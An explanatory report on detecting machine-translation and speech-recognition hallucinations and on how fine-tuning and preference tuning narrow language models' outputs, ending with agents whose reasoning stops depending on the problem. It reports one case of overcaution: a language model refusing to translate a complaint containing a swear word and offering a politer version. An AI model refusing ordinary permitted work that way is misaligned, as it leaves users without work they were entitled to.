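The 1% cut-off, though, meant that the detector could flag at most 10,000 of the million back-translations, however bad they were. It therefore had to leave at least 166,184 of the many-to-one model's 176,184 repeats unflagged. The one-to-many and fixed models produced fewer than 70 repeats each from the same million sentences, which suggests that the damaged data caused nearly all of the many-to-one model's repeats. The true number of hallucinations was probably far above 7,280.

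The share of repeats in the lowest 1% is more informative. It was about 3% for the original human translations and 73% for the many-to-one model's back-translations. But a fixed percentage is a problem in a healthy system, because some translations will always be in the lowest 1% even if all of them are good.

The detector also missed almost all the loops. Across the four back-translation runs, 315 translations met the test for repeated phrases, and only two of those were in the lowest 1% for similarity. A loop usually repeats words that belong to the right topic, so its embedding stays close to that of the source. Given a German definition of the word "aporia", one system produced a useless translation that was still clearly on topic: "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

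### The rule on an ordinary system

Raunak and colleagues had planted the errors that their detector found. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested the rule on a German-to-English system with ordinary training data. They ran it and several other detectors over 1.3 million translations and had professional translators label 3,415 of the most suspicious ones. The translators found 118 fully detached hallucinations.

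This system also had a stock sentence, "The staff were very friendly and helpful." It gave that translation for a sentence about opening a room's windows to enjoy the view, and for another about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming.

The repeated-translation rule did badly. It flagged 47 translations, of which 18 were correct, 19 had less serious errors and 10 were hallucinations. It caught only 7 of the 118 fully detached hallucinations.

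The cause was the weak mismatch condition, not a lack of repetition. The 118 translations contained only 44 different texts, so at least 75 of them shared their exact wording with another. Guerreiro and colleagues measured translation quality with COMET-QE, a model that predicts how people would rate a translation, and it missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations. They argue that adding such a filter generally does more harm than good. The best detector they tested was the translation system's own confidence in its output, and also requiring a low COMET-QE score discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that detector had found.

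Exact matching has limits too. Only four of the 44 texts were exact copies of a training target, though many contained long fragments common in the training data. For a sentence about a camper van with space for two, the system produced the line about friendly staff and added "The room was clean and comfortable." A rule that matches only identical outputs would count this as a new sentence, so it needs to group near-duplicates first.

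Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, report finding the sentence about the staff 104 times in a 380-row extract of the dataset and say that the data looks synthetic. The data came from a working model, but 104 is probably too high. The dataset has only 294 hallucinations, so some examples seem to appear more than once in the extract.

### Choosing a better test of mismatch

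Dale and colleagues used the same 3,415 translations to compare ways of measuring mismatch. They set each detector to catch 90% of the fully detached hallucinations and measured what share of its alarms were correct. That share was 6% for COMET-QE, 21% for an improved version of LASER, 31% for the translation system's own confidence and 70% for LaBSE, another model that compares sentences across languages.

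LASER and LaBSE do not perform equally well, though an operator might easily assume they do because both are embedding models. LaBSE was essentially trained to match sentences with candidate translations. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings of translations, and few of those translations were bad enough to resemble a hallucination.

Even LaBSE works well for only one type of error, fully detached hallucinations. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) measured its false alarms for each type, again with the detector set to catch 90%. It wrongly flagged 0.52% of other translations when detecting fully detached hallucinations, 29% for partly detached ones and 50% for loops.

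With a false alarm rate of 0.52%, most alarms will be false when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a system produces a million translations and 100 of them are fully detached. The detector would catch 90 and raise about 5,200 false alarms. The false alarm rate in practice might be lower, because the dataset consisted of translations that had already looked suspicious, but a second condition would still be valuable.

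Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, combined two signals of hallucination and tested them on 10,000 ordinary news sentences. One signal was LASER similarity, and the other tracked which source words influenced the output, since a hallucinating model tends to rely on the same few words from start to finish. Alone, each signal was right about fewer than half of the twenty translations it flagged most strongly. When the researchers set each signal to flag 1% of the translations and kept only those that both flagged, eight of the remaining nine were hallucinations. This supports requiring two different kinds of evidence, but nine translations are too few for a reliable estimate, and the test can't show how many hallucinations the combination missed.

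Mismatch between a source and its translation is harder to measure in languages with little training data. *HalOmi* (2023), a set of human-labelled translations covering 18 language pairs, found that detectors relying on an outside model "substantially fail" for such languages, while signals from inside the translation system do much better. Hallucinations are also most common in these languages. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found average rates above 10% for a family of large open models translating between them and English. Some of the hallucinations were toxic, and these recurred across many sources and in more than one model. The paper traced them to web text behind the models' shared training data. Switching to another model from the same family often failed to remove detached hallucinations, so agreement between two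 related systems is weak evidence that a translation is right.

### Silence transcribed as "thank you"

Speech recognition has a similar problem. A mismatch between recording and transcript is easy to detect when the recording contains no speech, because any text is then a hallucination. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings in an experiment described in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

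*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) counted how often Whisper's invented text repeated. Of 41,231 different outputs, 1,270 (3%) appeared more than once, and these accounted for 67% of all hallucinations. A search for repeats would therefore have found two-thirds of the hallucinations and missed the rest.

*HALAS* (2026), a collection of labelled errors from several modern speech recognisers, found that the errors were similarly concentrated on short phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". People often say these phrases, so when a recording does contain speech, repeated output has to be checked against the audio before it is treated as a sign of error.

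### Translation by language models

General-purpose language models make different errors from dedicated translation systems. When Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, its hallucinations were mostly text in the wrong language, added material and statements that it could not translate the sentence. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation company, also report refusals. When asked to translate a complaint containing a swear word, one model apologised and offered to translate a more polite version. The same apology could follow many sources, like the line about hotel staff.

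Recent detectors tend to drop the repetition test and focus on mismatches between source and translation. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) scores each translation's similarity to its source and flags every translation beyond a fixed threshold. Unlike Raunak and colleagues' method, this approach doesn't cap the number of flags, so that number can rise with the number of errors.

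A similarity score for a whole sentence can still miss a small invented detail. In one of Vasileva and Sim's examples, an English sentence about a nuclear and missile programme named no country, but the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. They found LaBSE inadequate for errors this small and instead looked for runs of two or more words with no counterpart in the source. On English-to-Italian translations, this method caught 17 of 22 small additions but also raised 59 false alarms. A few of those were clarifications a good human translator would make, such as spelling out an abbreviation. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which covers Sinhala-to-English translation, also works below the sentence level and labels each output word separately.

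## How preference tuning narrows what language models say

A *base model* is a language model that has only learned to continue text. Given a customer's question, it might answer, add more questions or write the rest of an imaginary forum thread. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference tuning. The assistant is far more useful than the base model, but its outputs tend to be less varied. When someone asks the open model Qwen3 for a random weekday, it picks Wednesday about 80% of the time, according to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a forum post.

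To treat similar outputs as a warning sign, an operator has to know how similar a working assistant's outputs normally are. It also matters whether tuning reduces variety among responses to the same input (per-input diversity) or across different inputs (cross-input diversity), and nearly all the research measures only per-input diversity.

### The wedding-party model

In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of Mode Collapse* on the forum LessWrong. Janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time someone asked it "Are bugs real?" The post also repeated a story about a model that OpenAI had trained to produce text with a positive sentiment, whose writing tended to end up at a wedding party whatever the opening. The wedding parties are closer to what an operator should worry about because they followed unrelated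 openings, while the answers about bugs show low diversity for a single input.

Janus at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this form of preference tuning, a *reward model* predicts how people would rate an answer, and training pushes the language model towards answers with higher predicted ratings. This was later corrected, because OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on model outputs that people had rated highly, without using RLHF. *RLHF Does Not Appear to Differentially Cause Mode-Collapse*, a 2023 reply on the same forum, argued that RLHF was no more to blame than other instruction tuning.

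Outsiders could examine only finished models, though, so they couldn't tell which stage of training had done what.

### A controlled test on Reddit posts

Kirk and colleagues trained the models themselves. They started from LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and taught it to summarise Reddit posts in three ways:

- The SFT version learned from about 120,000 example summaries.
- The RLHF version continued from the SFT version. A reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons scored its summaries, and a penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the SFT version.
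- The best-of-16 version left the SFT model unchanged, but drew 16 summaries for each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

They then computed both kinds of diversity from 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

| | Per-input diversity after RLHF, compared with SFT | Cross-input diversity after RLHF, compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | Much lower | Slightly lower |
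| Meaning (embedding distance) | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Logic (NLI diversity) | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |

Best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF, but its outputs across different inputs were about as diverse in wording and meaning as SFT's, or more so. The reward model alone therefore can't explain why outputs became less diverse across inputs under RLHF.

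Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on models that follow general instructions, which are closer to a deployed assistant, and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect the measures are at fault, because these work best on short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The controlled evidence for a drop in diversity across inputs therefore comes only from short summaries.

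They describe the drop as cross-input mode collapse, a bias towards one style of text whatever the input. That description is fair, but it doesn't mean that RLHF made the summaries depend less on the posts. The identity H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X) suggests that they came to depend more on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT model's summaries have a pooled variety of 10 bits, of which 4 remain once you know the post. Input dependence is then 6 bits. If RLHF cuts the pooled variety to 9.5 bits and the remainder to 2, input dependence rises to 7.5 bits.

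This is only suggestive, but it fits another of their results. When GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, the RLHF model did better than the SFT model. That would be odd if RLHF had made the summaries less relevant to the posts.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Modern training has more stages, and Karouzos and colleagues measured how each one affected Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released saved copies, or *checkpoints*, from every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarising, maths, programming and story writing. For most tasks they used 500 prompts and collected 16 answers to each.

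The checkpoints belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples generated by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks where a program can check the result. Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages with different data, including SFT examples from several versions of GPT. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL.

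The table shows how much embedding diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's.

| | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, which means sixteen answers from a finished model varied less than two unrelated answers would. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the final score was 1.3.

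In some cases, preference tuning caused most of the loss of diversity. When the Instruct line summarised news articles from the XSum collection, embedding diversity fell from 0.451 in the base model to 0.282 after SFT and to 0.083 after DPO. In the Think line, SFT alone had already lowered it to 0.090, so there was little left for DPO to remove.

The Instruct and Think lines are not independent experiments, because the Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. The Instruct row doesn't show that starting point, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. The Instruct line's own SFT stage raised this to 62%.

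All these scores are computed separately for each prompt and then averaged, so they can't show whether a finished model gives the same answer to different prompts.

Story writing shows why developers accept the loss of variety. The Vendi Score for stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although the Think line's wording became more varied. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, judging pairs of stories, preferred those of the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons. The Think and Instruct models' margin is hard to dismiss, even though Karouzos and colleagues warn that AI judges have known limitations on creative work.

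Someone who asks for one story is probably better off with the tuned model, but its lack of variety is a problem for someone who asks for ten, or for a teacher whose thirty pupils have all used the same prompt.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Losing variety is an improvement when the lost answers were wrong. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8 or 9 of its 16 answers right and the finished Think model got about 15, so much of the base model's variety consisted of different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again on correct answers only. The table shows how much of the original drop remained.

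| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths problems | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, then, nearly all of the narrowing came from removing wrong answers. On IFEval most of it came from removing acceptable ones.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, studied the same question by counting only outputs that work. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and had each model write 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on a combined measure of validity and variety, even though they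 had more duplicates among their valid programs.

Preference tuning can lower the share of working programs that are distinct while raising their number. In a hypothetical example, 8 of an SFT model's 32 programs run and 7 of those differ, so 88% of its working programs are distinct. If 28 of a tuned model's 32 programs run and 14 differ, only 50% are distinct, but the user has twice as many distinct working programs to choose from. On creative writing, where an AI judge rated quality and similarity, preference-tuned models again did better when the score accounted for quality.

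An operator who installs a better model may see diversity scores fall because the assistant makes fewer mistakes. But repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model they tested less accurate, because the models converged on the misconception.

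### An objective with one best answer

One explanation for the narrowing is that developers ask for it without meaning to. RL for language models usually maximises a reward R minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model, called the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined which model would score best on that objective. Write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

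π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

For any two answers a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is then

[π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

Because the reward is inside an exponential, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers, a and b, and β is 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used. If a's reward is higher by 0.1, a becomes about 7 times as likely as b. If it is higher by 0.5, a becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the tuned model almost never produces b.

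When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, so a correct but unusual answer remains unusual however weak the penalty is. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives good but rare answers a bonus. By the formula above, an answer a hundredth as likely as a common one needs an extra reward of β × ln(100), or 0.23 when β is 0.05, to become equally likely. They report that MARA improved the diversity of language models and of a model that designs molecules, with no loss in quality.

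The exponential harms an assistant only if the reward model gives different scores to answers that are about equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating noticeably less well among answers that people had rated similarly. Part of that decline is unavoidable, since narrowing the range of any quantity tends to weaken its correlation with others, but the result is consistent with reward models scoring some answers above others that are about as good.

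The theory accounts for one loss of diversity in Olmo 3's training. On GSM8K, the RL stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity, as one would expect when a reward for correct answers concentrates the model on its most reliable method. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for working code also kept less diversity (88%) than the one rewarded for following instructions (99%).

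The formula fits other results poorly. The largest loss in the Think line came during SFT, which uses no reward. Under the formula, a stronger penalty should preserve more of the model's original variety, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, per-input diversity fell further. RL-Zero training had no penalty, which should cause the greatest loss of diversity, yet those models kept 93% of theirs on average. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six lost about half. The formula describes the best possible model for the objective, and training can stop well before reaching it.

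Two other papers also attribute mode collapse to the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising average reward itself causes collapse, so too little exploration or too weak a penalty doesn't fully explain it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a qualitative prediction about a model that cannot represent the ideal spread over all correct answers. When the penalty is weak, such a model should score better on the objective by concentrating on a few answers that it reliably gets right.

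### Raters who like familiar text

The rewards themselves may favour sameness. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from psychological research finding that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this bias, they will rate typical answers above equally good alternatives.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. They then measured how typical each answer was by its probability under a base model, and modelled the rating as

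r = r_true + α × log π_ref + noise

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α measures the bias towards typical text. The estimates of α with two base models were 0.57 and 0.65, each ±0.07, so answers to which a base model assigned higher probability got higher ratings for helpfulness. Some of those answers may have been clearer, though, and a rater who prefers the clearer of two correct answers isn't showing a bias.

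Zhang and colleagues combine this with the same formula for the best possible model. Among answers of equal usefulness, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to the power γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose the base model chooses among three equally good jokes about coffee:

| | Base model | γ = 3 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 50% | 78% | 99.4% |
| Joke B | 30% | 17% | 0.6% |
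| Joke C | 20% | 5% | 0.01% |

A mild preference for joke A turns into near certainty, although nobody thought it was funnier.

The formula sharpens the model's answers to one request at a time, but it can also make answers to different requests more alike when the same reply is the most likely one for many of them. Suppose a base model gives a lost parcel and a double charge the same stock reply 40% of the time, and divides the rest equally among three replies specific to each problem. At γ = 3, both customers get the stock reply 73% of the time. Research chatbots that answered "I don't know" already favoured the same reply for many inputs before anyone applied preference tuning to them, and sharpening would have made this worse.

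The size of γ in practice is unclear. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the whole is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 becomes about 0.006. Even with β at 0.05, γ would then be only about 1.1. This isn't a proper estimate either, because human ratings and reward scores use different scales. The study is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that this preference is a main cause of collapse.

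A remedy called *verbalized sampling* requires no training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, report that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only for the answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Neither prompt is much use when a customer with a missing parcel wants one reply.

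### Learning from two teachers

The Think line lost most of its variety during SFT, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the training examples. SFT trains a model to reproduce the answers it sees, and answers from two related teachers probably cover only a small part of the acceptable ones. The drop was especially steep on questions where people legitimately disagree. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, the finished Think model's embedding diversity was 78% below the base model's.

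The Instruct line supports this explanation, because SFT on a broader set of sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. But its data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the written reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the collapse "co-varies" with the data, and they call for experiments that change the data directly. Both lines also ended with similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38% and 34%, so the broader examples seem to have delayed the loss more than prevented it.

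Another possibility is that writing out reasoning narrows the final answer. To check, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip the reasoning and answer at once. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task. The scores they list for summarising disagree:

| Embedding diversity | Base model | Think, with reasoning | Think, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
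| News articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning restored most of the lost variety. Much of that variety may have come from worse outputs, since the quality of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries fell by 48%. For stories and contested questions, diversity stayed close to its collapsed level, so the conclusion holds for those tasks.

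### The chat template

Before a user's message reaches an assistant, software usually wraps it in a *chat template*, markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself narrows the output. They ran five tuned models on nine tasks, once with the full template and once with only the instruction.

Output was more varied without the chat template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Llama 3's completions of short everyday stories, for instance, had an embedding diversity of 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When the researchers asked for 1,024 random news headlines, the results were mostly science stories with the template, but also covered sports, health and politics without it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, as did keeping just the words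 "user" and "assistant".

Their explanation is that the template appears throughout instruction tuning, so models learn to associate it with a narrow way of answering. If so, the template triggers a narrowness that tuning created. Karouzos and colleagues' test of skipping the reasoning can't support or rule out this explanation, because it left the template in place.

One of the study's five models, Tulu 3 SFT, had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, and its output with the full template was the most varied on all nine tasks. The models come from different families, so many things besides preference tuning could explain the difference.

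A public assistant can hardly do without the template. Yun and colleagues found that a format consistent with training matters for solving maths problems and following precise instructions, and these tasks are closer to customer service than writing random headlines is.

### Different models with the same ideas

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that an operator who sends the same request to another company's model may not get a very independent second opinion. They collected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer from real conversations with chatbots, and chose 100 of them for a detailed study of 25 models. Each model answered each of the 100 requests 50 times.

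In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on an embedding scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

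Changing how the models choose words helped only partly. *Min-p* sampling excludes improbable words, with a cutoff that depends on how confident the model is. When the researchers used it at a high temperature, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request still had a similarity above 0.8.

These figures have no human comparison, so it's hard to know how alarming they are. If fifty people were each asked to write a one-sentence metaphor about time, a fair number might also compare it to a river.

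Jiang and colleagues also report that answers picked at random from the whole collection, most of which would respond to different requests, had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. They give this figure only as a guide to the scale, but it also helps show whether answers depend on requests. If answers to the same request have a similarity of 0.8 and answers to different requests have 0.2 or less, a matching test should be easy to pass. These models repeat themselves a great deal but still respond to what people ask, at least in topic.

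In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright and colleagues (2026) at the University of Copenhagen asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 phrasings taken from real chats, and measured how varied the factual claims in the answers were. Nearly all the models made less varied claims than a basic web search returned. Newer models tended to give more varied claims than older ones, larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones, and supplying a model with retrieved documents increased variety.

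The questions differ in wording but share a topic, so this falls between repeating one request and sending unrelated ones. Web search is also a demanding standard because its results come from many authors. Some of those authors are wrong, and variety among claims doesn't make them accurate.

### Models that vary too much

Tuning doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, September 2026) compares the variety of models' answers with that of the people they were supposed to imitate. It uses the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. Suppose people choose among three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Two people then agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model's split is 80%, 15% and 5%, two of its answers agree with probability 0.665. The ratio of the model's probability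 to the people's is 1.75. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models questions from three large opinion surveys and told them what kind of person to imitate. Typical ratios were between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models and close to 1 for the fourth. After supervised fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 or more real responses, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

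The results were different for programming problems. Exact matches between whole programs are too rare to count, so Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar the programs' structures were. Before further fine-tuning, two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than human ones, while two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied. Training on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

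They also proved that the gap between a model's matching probability and the target's is at most the square root of the *KL divergence* between the model and the target, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. This offers a simple explanation for the Think line's losses. If two teachers wrote very similar examples, a model that learned them well would be narrow even though its training had worked as intended.

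Fine-tuning on little data can make a model's outputs too varied or too narrow. In a synthetic language where the researchers knew every probability, small models trained from scratch were too varied with the fewest examples and mostly too narrow with more. Among the survey models, the one that started close to the human level of variety became much too narrow when fine-tuned on smaller amounts of data, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, but recovered with more data. An operator who fine-tunes an assistant on a few hundred past conversations could therefore make it more repetitive.

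## Agents whose reasoning stopped depending on the problem

*RAGEN-2*, published by Wang and colleagues in April 2026, directly measured whether a model still uses its prompt. Most research on preference tuning can't show this because it compares a model's answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train *agents*, language models that work through a task by taking actions. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. As training went on, their reasoning stayed varied in wording but depended less and less on the problem.

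Here is an invented example using Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. For one puzzle, an agent might write, "I'll find the box and plan a safe route to the target." For a very different puzzle, it might write, "The box has to reach the target, so I need a path that avoids the walls." Both are sensible, but each would suit the other puzzle equally well.

### Four combinations of variety and dependence

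The entropy identity splits pooled variety into input dependence and per-input diversity. An agent can be high or low on each, which gives four cases:

| | High input dependence | Low input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| High per-input diversity | *Diverse reasoning*: several approaches to each problem, all specific to it | *Template collapse*: varied wording that would suit any problem |
| Low per-input diversity | *Compressed reasoning*: one fixed line of reasoning for each problem | *Low-entropy collapse*: much the same text for every problem |

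People who train models this way usually monitor entropy as a measure of per-input diversity. A fall in entropy can mean the model has found a reliable method, so *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats a fall as a fault only if it lasts and the reward has stopped improving. That rule could catch low-entropy collapse but would miss template collapse, in which entropy stays high.

Wang and colleagues want diverse reasoning because an agent that is still learning has to try different approaches. But an assistant deployed by a shop could work well with compressed reasoning.

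### Scoring each trace under every prompt

To estimate input dependence, they ask how well each piece of reasoning, or *trace*, fits the problem it came from compared with other problems:

1. Take a batch of P prompts and collect several traces for each.
2. Give the model a prompt followed by a trace, and read off the probability it assigns to that trace. The model writes nothing new at this step.
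3. Repeat this for every trace under every prompt in the batch.
4. For the matching test, count how often a trace is most probable under its own prompt. Chance is 1 in P, or 1.56% with 64 prompts.
5. For a finer estimate, compare the trace's probability under its own prompt with its average probability under all P prompts, and average the result over all traces:

Estimate = average of [log p(trace | own prompt) − log(average of p(trace | prompt) over the batch)]

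Here are two agents with three prompts and one trace for each. The probabilities are invented and multiplied by a large constant that cancels out.

| Trace written for | Under A | Under B | Under C | Average | Own prompt / average | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Healthy agent:** A | 90 | 6 | 3 | 33 | 2.73 | 1.45 |
| B | 5 | 80 | 11 | 32 | 2.50 | 1.32 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 1.50 | 0.58 |
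| **Collapsed agent:** A | 31 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| B | 22 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 41 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 0.98 | −0.04 |

The healthy agent's traces all fit their own prompts best, so it scores 3 out of 3 on the matching test. Its estimated input dependence is 1.12 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three prompts. The collapsed agent's traces all fit prompt A best, so it scores 1 out of 3, which is no better than chance. Its estimated input dependence is practically zero. Its trace for C is more probable under prompt C than the healthy agent's (39 against 24), but generic text is easy to predict under any prompt.

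Wang and colleagues also divide each log-probability by the length of the trace. One version of the estimate then rescales the result by how much scores vary within the batch and smooths it over time. This makes training curves steadier but leaves the score without a natural unit. The matching test is easier to interpret because its chance level is known. It is 12.5% for the batches of 8 prompts used in most of their runs.

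The method needs no second model, but it requires a lot of scoring. With 16 traces for each of 8 prompts, scoring every trace against every prompt means scoring 1,024 pairs, and in 896 of them the trace came from a different prompt.

After the first step, the prompt includes everything the agent has seen and written so far, so a trace might match its prompt best by repeating earlier reasoning rather than by responding to the puzzle. Versions of the estimate that use only the first step avoid this problem.

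### Input dependence fell first

The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used seven environments:

- Sokoban, in which the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad move can make a puzzle unsolvable
- FrozenLake, in which it crosses a slippery grid without falling into a hole
- MetaMathQA, a set of maths questions
- Countdown, in which it combines given numbers to reach a target
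- SearchQA, in which it answers questions by searching
- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- DeepCoder, a set of programming problems

Most of the reported results come from the first four. The researchers compared four related training algorithms (PPO, DAPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO), running each for up to 400 rounds. In each round, the agent usually made 16 attempts at each of 8 prompts, and a program scored each attempt.

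In ordinary training, accuracy on the matching test fell early, while entropy stayed high. The agent's success rate fell only later. Wang and colleagues therefore describe falling input dependence as an early warning. Checking the output format would have missed the problem in some runs, which had near-perfect formatting but low input dependence.

High entropy can have a separate cause. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) found that entropy repeatedly surges and subsides during agent training. The model represents successful and failed attempts similarly, so training that discourages failures also makes successes less likely. The agent then repeats sentences more often and invents product details. Someone monitoring only entropy might mistake this for useful variety.

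Shorter reasoning is another ambiguous sign. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning became shorter in all eight training runs where they checked its length, and they treat this as a symptom of template collapse. But one of those runs, on Sokoban, used the remedy they recommend, which is supposed to keep reasoning dependent on the input. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a different cause of shorter reasoning. On tasks involving subjective judgement, the model improved faster when it answered without reasoning, so training favoured short outputs.

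### How much a correlation of 0.39 is worth

Across runs with different training settings, one version of the input-dependence estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while entropy measures had rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

A correlation of +0.39 is modest. Ranking the runs by input dependence accounts for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in their ranking by success. If both quantities follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the run with higher input dependence would be more successful in about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The entropy correlations are too close to zero to give much support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that entropy points in the wrong direction.

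Part of the +0.39 correlation may also come from the choice of runs. Some runs used a filter that tended to raise both input dependence and success, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

The link breaks down badly in some individual runs. In one experiment, they trained agents on Sokoban with different rules for choosing which prompts to learn from. Four of the results were:

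| Prompts used for training | Highest success rate | Matching accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Those with the most varied rewards, up to 90% of the total variance | 38% | 84% |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest reward variance | 45% | 36% |
| Those selected by length of reasoning | 16% | 91% |

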